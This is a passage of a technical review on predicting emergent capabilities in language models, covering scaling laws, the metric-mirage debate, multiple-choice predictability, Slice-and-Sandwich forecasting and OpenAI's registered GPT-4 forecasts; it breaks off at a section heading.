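# Mechanistic models and trend extrapolation as ways to predict emergent AI capabilities

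## What it means to predict an emergent capability

An emergent capability is an ability on which AI models perform near chance level up to some model size or training step, and well above chance soon after. Chance level is the score from blind guessing, such as 25 percent on a test with four options per question. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of such sums right, while the version with 175 billion got 80 percent (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). The average error of language models falls smoothly over similar ranges.

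Researchers have tried to predict emergent capabilities in two ways. One is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past losses, scores or dates and extending it, without modeling how a network learns the capability. The other is to build a mechanistic model, an account of what a network must learn to have the capability, and derive from it whether or when the capability will appear.

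### Pretraining, loss and the parts of a network

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. Each shift is called a training step. Nobody programs addition or translation into the network, so any such ability it acquires is a by-product of training it to predict text.

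The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. Pretraining loss is the average per-token loss over a large amount of text, so lower is better.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, which lets researchers later test when an ability appeared. Each run also has a seed, a random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same network design and training text but different seeds end up with different weights.

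Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. This training changes the model's weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the input and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights.

Nearly all the relevant models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Most of these layers contain several attention heads. For each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and passes information forward according to those weights. Researchers can identify what some heads do. A previous-token head, for example, puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one. A structure like this is a precursor to an ability if it forms before the ability and the ability depends on it.

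### A scaling law, and what it leaves out

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or computing power. In the best-known one, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses of more than 400 models with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since text is partly unpredictable whoever reads it. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite network, and the term with D is the penalty for having seen only a finite amount of text. People often call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team went on to train.

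The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The law's practical advice to grow parameters and tokens in about equal proportion still holds with the corrected constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust to various changes in the analysis.

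With the refitted constants, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens should reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.175, or about 2.17. Multiplying both quantities by ten, which takes about a hundred times the computation, lowers the predicted loss to 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. This means the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 11 percent to about 14 percent.

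The formula predicts only the average loss and has no term for specific abilities such as arithmetic or Persian. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do. Suppose, for illustration, that one training token in a million depends on being able to add, and that learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then drops by 0.000005. The drop between the two models above was 40,000 times as large, so nobody could tell from that curve when a model had learned to add, let alone forecast when one would.

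In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose test scores stayed near chance, but this improvement did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would start to move.

It is also unclear how far the loss curve can be trusted. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that scaling laws come from empirical observation and are not guaranteed to hold, although theorists have proposed explanations for them.

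### What counts as emergent

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They describe performance that stays near random up to a critical threshold and then rises well above it, so they plainly mean to exclude abilities that grow gradually with scale, although their definition, taken literally, includes them. They add that the threshold can change, since better training data, for example, may let a smaller model acquire the ability. The definition is still in use, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also reports the dispute over whether the suddenness comes from the choice of test score.

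CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that the definition usually comes with two further ideas, that the ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it. If emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition, a successful forecast only shows that the ability was not emergent, and no evidence could bear on whether emergent abilities can be predicted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a version of this objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They accept that data could refute the claim that "loss falls as a power law of compute". But they think data could not refute the claim that "new abilities will unexpectedly appear as loss falls", because it specifies neither which abilities will appear nor when. Defining emergence by the shape of the performance curve alone avoids this problem, because it leaves open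 whether emergent abilities can be predicted.

Complexity scientists have a different objection. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as a reorganization of a system after which a new, shorter description of it is enough, as fluid dynamics is enough to describe water without tracking molecules. Under this definition, an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. This seems a fair point about the word, but developers would still want to predict a jump in a score from 1 percent to 80 percent, whatever it is called. The definition is useful in practice because it gives researchers a reason to look inside the network, where a mechanistic model has to begin.

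### Model size, training time and calendar time

"When will the ability appear?" can mean three things.

Most of the benchmark literature is about how capabilities change with model size. Each point on the curve is a separate, finished model, and the forecaster uses the small models to predict what a larger one will do. Training models is expensive, so there are usually few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve looks like a jump when it is plotted from five models spread over many orders of magnitude. With many more models, the study could often predict where the transition would occur using models that scored only slightly above chance.

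A forecaster can also follow the checkpoints of a single model and try to predict the training step at which a capability will emerge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines this point as the first step at which the model's most probable next token is the correct answer. Across ten seeds for each size of Pythia, a public family of language models, larger models reached this point earlier on average, but the step varied from seed to seed, and some seeds at the smaller sizes never reached it. So even a developer with a perfect curve across model sizes could not be sure when, or whether, a particular run would gain the capability.

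Governments and the public mostly care about the calendar year in which some AI system will have a given capability. That year depends on the training process and also on budgets, chip supply, new methods, and tricks discovered after a model is finished. For example, asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved results on mathematical tasks without retraining. CSET describes forecasting competitions that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, ran on questions of this kind. Forecasters in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but those asked in 2022 about 2023 came much closer.

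Successfully predicting an ability on one of these axes does not mean predicting it on another, and the same ability can look quite different on each. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters for the ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. In all three, the ability rose sharply at about the same point in training, after some 2.1 billion tokens. A plot of the ability against model size at the end of training shows no threshold among these models, because the smallest had already passed it.

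### The two approaches and the ground between them

Trend extrapolation requires no understanding of the network, so anyone can apply it to any measured ability. But when an ability is at chance level, its scores are flat, and extending them predicts no improvement. Forecasters get around this by extending another quantity that is already changing, such as loss, and then working out how the ability depends on it, which requires separate evidence.

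A mechanistic model can in principle predict an ability before any network has it, but somebody must first work out what the network has to learn, and for most abilities nobody has. Sometimes the architecture alone gives a partial answer. Wei and colleagues remark that a task needing a certain number of sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) derives the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to solve a retrieval task at a given difficulty. Such a derivation rules out success for networks that are too shallow, but it doesn't establish whether or when a deep enough network will learn the task.

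In practice the approaches form a range. The Chinchilla law is fitted to data, but Hoffmann and colleagues derived its form by splitting the loss into three sources. Theory also suggested exponents of about one half for the two penalties, while the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Howe's forecasting rule for small transformers starts from a mechanistic signal, the appearance of previous-token heads, which are a precursor of the ability to continue repeated sequences. The rule forecasts that the ability will arrive 975 steps later, give or take 150. Howe measured that delay on earlier runs, and there is no theory of the network from which to derive it.

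A trend fit also relies on assumptions about causes. Extending a curve assumes that whatever produced the old points, including the architecture, data quality and training recipe, will also produce the new ones. Researchers usually leave these assumptions unstated until the trend breaks, whereas when a mechanistic model fails, they can look for the stated assumption that was wrong.

### Steinhardt's argument against pure extrapolation

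Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, argued that pure trend extrapolation undermines itself if emergence is common. Steinhardt's introduction to the same series, *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts two worldviews among people who think about AI risk. Those with the Engineering worldview reason empirically from existing systems and expect current problems and trends to continue. Those with the Philosophy worldview reason about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out.

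The argument starts from four qualitative changes in machine learning, each brought on by a quantitative one. Around 1995, cheap storage made machine learning practical. Around 2015, enough computing power made deep neural networks the leading method. Few-shot prompting appeared in 2020. Grokking, in which a small network that has long since memorized its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right, followed in 2021. These changes seem to be coming faster. If trends are breaking more often, that is itself a trend, and anyone who extrapolates consistently has to extend it too and expect their other extrapolations to fail.

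The logic is neat, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on only four events, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency had probably shaped the list. The events also differ greatly in scale. The turn to machine learning remade a whole field, whereas grokking was a finding about small networks on artificial tasks. And a trend can break in one quantity while continuing in another. Pretraining loss kept falling smoothly while few-shot abilities appeared, so part of the lesson may be to choose better quantities to extrapolate.

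Steinhardt still wanted to use extrapolation. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* says that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far if they are interpreted with care. One of his cases is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network err. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and they have persisted through large-scale pretraining and the arrival of few-shot learning. When a commenter objected that all the evidence for qualitative shifts had come from the Engineering side, Steinhardt replied that he considered neither worldview superior. He gave data 70 percent of the weight and philosophy 30 percent, and he thought a split of 95 to 5 in either direction was indefensible.

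Mechanistic models do not quite fit either label. Like Philosophy, they involve reasoning from causes to things no one has yet observed, but an experimenter can check them against a training run. (Steinhardt's later principles for predicting capabilities, which start from what training rewards, are closer to Philosophy.) If emergence is common, his argument shows that a forecaster needs some method besides extending the curve, but not that such a method will work. Evidence for that has to come from the record of actual forecasts, and a few questions are useful for reading that record.

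### Questions to ask of a forecast

One test of a prediction is whether it was made before the event. Many published "predictions" are curves fitted to existing results, with the largest models held back as a test. That is better than no test, but the researcher could still have tried several curves and kept the one that worked. CSET raises a related doubt about the alternative scores that turn sudden gains into smooth ones, since researchers devised them only after seeing the jumps. The cleanest practice, which Howe follows, is to publish every constant before training new models, then score the forecast once.

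A prediction's lead is how far in advance it comes before the capability appears. Within a training run, lead is the number of training steps between the two. Across model sizes, one can express it as the ratio of computing power between the largest model the forecaster used and the model in which the capability appeared. In calendar time, lead is measured in months or years and has to be compared with how long a response takes. Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), estimated that new capabilities take between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to adapt.

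A forecast's stated interval can be too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put one exponent, which governs how fast model size should grow with computing power, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, while the team probably had fewer than 500. The optimization software had stopped too early. Extrapolation can be uncertain even when the software works correctly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit did. When extended far beyond the data, those curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Loss is more predictable than ability, so a forecast that goes through loss to an ability inherits this spread and adds the uncertainty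 of the link between them. Stated intervals can be checked by their coverage, which means that over many forecasts, intervals labeled 90 percent should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

A test of a prediction method must count false alarms, because a method that always predicts emergence would catch every emergent ability. Counting them requires cases in which the ability does not appear, and a list of emergent abilities contains none. Howe defines the false-alarm rate as the share of these negative runs in which the alarm goes off, and distinguishes runs that would have acquired the ability with more training, where an alarm is not a serious error, from runs in which the ability cannot form. To get enough runs of the second kind, Howe created them deliberately, for example by removing from the training data the repetition that the ability exploits.

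The last test is whether the prediction beat a simple baseline. Howe trained thirty small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and compared the precursor alarm with a rule that waits for the training loss to fall below a threshold. Howe chose the threshold with hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Both methods nearly matched the order in which the runs gained the ability, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, while the loss rule came only 50 steps before it, when the jump had already begun.

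## The abrupt gains reported on BIG-Bench and other few-shot tasks

### Flat curves and jumps, 2020 to 2022

The debate over emergent capabilities grew out of the GPT-3 results that OpenAI published in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained models of eight sizes and gave each one ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 problems. Only exactly correct answers counted. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and scored below 10 percent on the other eight tests. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 100 percent on two-digit addition and 94.2 percent on three-digit subtraction, but only 25 to 26 percent on four-digit problems and 9 to 10 percent on five-digit ones.

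Memorization explains little of this. A search of the training data for the three-digit problems found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also came from slips such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that the models were calculating the answers rather than recalling them. By contrast, the same models' scores on unscrambling words mostly rose smoothly with model size, and no model could restore a word written backward.

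BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, followed in 2022. Wei and colleagues drew on it heavily for their survey of emergent abilities, which plotted scores against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose only at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

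Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the task might require looking back and forth between the sentences, which GPT-3 can't do because it processes text in one direction only, so they proposed training a large bidirectional model. Google then scaled PaLM, which is also one-directional, to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and it scored above chance. Extrapolating the flat curve would have predicted no improvement, and reasoning about the architecture had led GPT-3's developers to propose a change that turned out to be unnecessary for scoring above chance.

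The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. The size needed for arithmetic has since fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies of at least 98.5 percent on simple addition and subtraction for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

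### Why the flat part gave no warning

Fitting an S-shaped curve in place of a straight line does not help, because flat data cannot locate the curve's rise. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test follows

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{-3(x-m)}}$$

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and m is the midpoint of the rise. Suppose also that the largest model so far has x = 22. If the midpoint lies at 24, this model's true accuracy is 0.19 percentage points above chance. If the midpoint lies at 26, the difference is 0.0005 points. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points, so the scores fit both curves equally well, though one puts the midpoint at a hundred times more compute and the other at ten thousand times more. Even to detect the larger of the two differences, a researcher would need around 200,000 questions.

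The scores fit a third possibility just as well: the ability never appears. Wei and colleagues found dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence but acknowledged that some abilities may never emerge. We can't tell from the curves which tasks will improve with scale and which won't.

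### The metric explanation

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that the trouble lay in how people were scoring the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the scaling law. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability p of getting a single token right, which is e to the power of minus the loss, rises smoothly as well. Now take an answer that is L tokens long and give credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

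$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{L}$$

The trio grant that independence is not strictly true and use it as an approximation. The effect on long answers is large.

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |

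As per-token accuracy p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, exact match on a ten-token answer climbs from 11 to 60 percent, while the number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.5 on average. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it has an 82 percent chance of scoring zero on a 200-problem test and appearing unable to do the task.

To test this account against the possibility of a real jump, the researchers queried four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, improvement was smooth. They also generated many more test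 problems to measure accuracy more finely. Even the small models then beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula implies. This is strong evidence for the account, because earlier papers had reported scores near zero for small models and the account correctly implied that larger tests would find above-chance accuracy.

For other model families, the trio had only published results. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the option the model rates most probable is correct and 0 otherwise. That share means less if most tasks use those two metrics anyway. BIG-Bench also made LaMDA's outputs public, and when the trio rescored these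 outputs with the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A few jumps will also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations in which to look for one.

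Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also deliberately produced apparent emergence in tasks where nobody had reported it. They trained small transformers to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose gradually with model size. When they gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got similar results with networks that reconstruct photographs or recognize digits.

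These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump on record. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that loss on the correct answers improved smoothly where accuracy jumped, and Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. Wei and colleagues considered this an incomplete explanation because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens.

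The metric explanation helps forecasters even if it doesn't cover everything, because it makes the jump in exact match predictable. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. Forecasters can estimate p in small models, extend its smooth trend and raise the result to the power L. The logarithm of that result is L log p, which is one reason to extrapolate success rates on a log scale, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The approach requires that p be measurable in small models and that the answer break up into tokens of similar difficulty. Arithmetic comes close to this, but an MMLU question does not.

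### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a separate reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) took five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that produce a score. They started with the log-probability the model gives the correct answer among everything it could write next. Exponentiating this gives the probability. Dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

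At each step the researchers measured how well a question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90 percent of questions started with a correlation above 0.75. Exponentiating the scores didn't change the ranking of models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options left only about 40 percent of questions above 0.75, and converting the result to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

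Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6, so knowing the 0.4 exactly isn't enough to predict the score. As compute grows, probability tends to rise on correct and incorrect options alike, presumably because larger models have a better idea of what sort of answer a question calls for. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varies by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, since a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them was competing with the correct answer.

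This narrows the 2023 claim, which used the Brier score as an example of a metric that makes progress smooth and predictable. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and the later study found that switching to it did not restore the lost correlation. A score can change smoothly with scale and still be hard to forecast for a particular benchmark. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, but they did not try this and, given the spread they found, were unsure whether such trends would extrapolate.

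### Tasks that need several skills at once

Probabilities can also multiply because the task itself requires several skills. If a task needs three independent skills and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time. When each skill reaches 90 percent, success rises to 73 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for p^L, with skills in place of tokens, but here scoring the final answer more leniently may not smooth the curve, because a model that lacks one skill may produce an answer that earns no partial credit. Researchers have to test each skill separately to see the gradual progress.

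Wei and colleagues had suggested building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and tracking how each improves. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using image generators instead of language models. They trained the generators on simple synthetic pictures that varied in attributes such as shape, color and size, and held back certain combinations. If success on a new combination is the product of success on its parts, it should stay low while the parts improve and then rise suddenly, and it did so over the course of training. The researchers chose the skills themselves, which makes the experiment clean but limits its use as a guide to language models.

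Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assumed that loss obeys a scaling law and that each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills. They derived that competence at combinations of skills improves at about the same rate as competence at single skills, even when there are far too many combinations for the training text to have covered them all. This is more optimistic than multiplying the success rates for single skills, which would put large combinations far behind. Arora, Goyal and others later built Skill-Mix, a benchmark that asks a model to write a short text displaying several randomly chosen skills at once, and GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. That result supports the claim that models can combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted which model would succeed.

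Michaud and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis, that networks learn language as many discrete pieces, or quanta. In their account, larger networks learn more quanta, and a network can do a task once it has all the quanta the task requires. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo thought the idea deserved more study and did not treat their own explanation as ruling out others.

The composition explanation is more useful to a forecaster than the metric explanation if the skills a task requires can be listed. For three-digit addition, these might be adding single digits, carrying, and keeping columns aligned, and a forecaster could test a small model on each. No such list exists for MMLU, so a forecaster doesn't know how many success rates to multiply together.

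### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

If scoring alone produced the jumps, a continuous score ought to remove them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this and also plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and evaluated the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, so their results on each benchmark fell on a single curve. Another 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch, largely followed the same curves.

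Performance on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. It is unclear why four tests in two languages and two answer formats share a threshold. Du and colleagues think these tests are harder than the rest. Question format cannot be the whole cause, because the reading test RACE also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and performance on it improved from the start.

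Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The change at a loss of 2.2 remained in both. The Brier score improved somewhat before that threshold, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. Lower scores are better, and on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected score of 1.5. Spreading the probability evenly halves that to 0.75. This is a reason to be wary of treating any smooth Brier curve, including those for LaMDA, as evidence that an ability was growing all along.

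In these plots, accuracy climbs gradually, not abruptly, once the loss falls below 2.2. The rise is still hard to extrapolate, because scores at losses above 2.2 give no sign of it. Loss thresholds have some predictive use, but only after one model has crossed them. A developer can then use a scaling law to predict which other combinations of model size and data will cross too. Such trade-offs between size and data explain how the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more and better-filtered text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. The 2.2 figure is also specific to one body of text and one tokenizer, so nobody can simply plug it into the Chinchilla formula, whose constants come from different text.

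Lubana and colleagues, who study emergence in small transformers, object that token edit distance ignores place value. If the right answer is 5,432, then 5,431 and 9,432 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 4,000. Smooth improvement in token edit distance may therefore show that models are getting more digits right without showing that they are getting better at addition.

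Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that on a BIG-Bench task that asks models to unscramble words, edit distance improved steadily among small models and then leveled off, while exact match stayed flat and then improved. The two measures were so weakly related that even a perfect forecast of one would have been little help in predicting the other. On three other tasks, Wu and Lo used a continuous score that depends only on the correct option's share of probability. Scores rose smoothly on Persian question answering but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

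The evidence so far therefore varies by task, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but others persist, including differences between training runs that vary only in their seed.

### Opposing trends beneath a flat average

Average performance can stay flat when models get better at some questions and worse at others. Wu and Lo looked for this by running 56 language models on MMLU and sorting its 14,042 questions into ten difficulty groups, based on how badly models below the point of emergence did on each question. They scored each answer as minus the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's share of probability, so higher is better.

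On the hardest questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose, forming a U. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell, and then kept rising, a pattern Wu and Lo call an inverted U followed by steady improvement. Below the scale at which the ability emerged, the two trends roughly canceled out, so average performance barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions began its final rise. Five BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities, including arithmetic and Persian question answering, showed this pattern to varying degrees.

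One hard MMLU question suggests how a model can get worse as it grows. It asks which way heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question lacked the word "doesn't". A slightly better model may learn to recognize the topic before it learns to handle the negation, and so become more confidently wrong. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error on new examples falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They offer both explanations as possibilities and did not test them directly.

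Part of the pattern might come from how the questions are sorted. The smallest models spread their probability almost evenly across the answers, so they score about the same on every question. Once models start to favor particular answers, they will gain on some questions and lose on others. A researcher who then labels those questions "easy" and "hard" from the same models' answers will see two diverging trends. The labels would then be less informative about the questions themselves, though the trends might still be useful for forecasting.

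Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the point of emergence:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the scores on easy questions and a parabola to those on hard ones, with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between score and accuracy among the small models.

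On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich overestimated the rise and the S-curve predicted a flat line. These are successes for extrapolation on tasks where it was expected to fail, and they came from finding quantities that were already changing.

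These successes also relied on hindsight, because Wu and Lo located the point of emergence by eye from the complete curve and used it to decide which models to include. A forecaster would not know that point in advance. When Wu and Lo cut the data off earlier, at up to 2.5 times less compute, most of the forecasts kept their shape. The degree of the polynomial mattered more. A seventh-degree curve for the easy questions, or a fourth- or sixth-degree curve for the hard ones, gave poor forecasts, and a third-degree curve for the easy questions was too flat on the Persian test.

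If one uses the correct answer's raw probability instead of its share among the options, the U-shapes on arithmetic and Persian question answering vanish and the trends become easier to extend. But raw probability is a weaker guide to accuracy, which is the result people care about. On the Persian test, the correlation between score and accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.60. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the same loss of information step by step.

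Nobody yet knows how often the method would predict emergence that doesn't occur. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and then level off must eventually turn upward, even if the models never improve. Wu and Lo did not find the opposing trends in three tasks without emergence, which is encouraging, but performance on those tasks improved steadily with scale. A harder test would be a task on which performance stays at chance even for the largest models. Wu and Lo advise against relying on any single method, since each could miss an emergent ability or predict one that never appears.

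## OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-4

While training GPT-4, OpenAI made the best-known early forecasts of a frontier model's performance. A run that large is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company developed training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale, and tested them by forecasting the run's final results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of loss and one of programming ability.

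### The loss and HumanEval forecasts

For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results from it. The loss in question was on the company's own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss came out very close to the fitted curve.

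For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that come with tests a program must pass. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the average over a set of problems P, with the sign flipped to make it positive. The constants α and k are positive. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the other 149 into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest bucket, the only one the report plots. Those for the other buckets were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the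 easiest problems.

Few forecasts of AI capabilities have extrapolated across a larger gap in compute. OpenAI named no public registry, so the timing of its forecasts rests on its word. It also gave no numerical errors for the buckets. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI also left much of the method undisclosed.

### Why the logarithm extrapolates better

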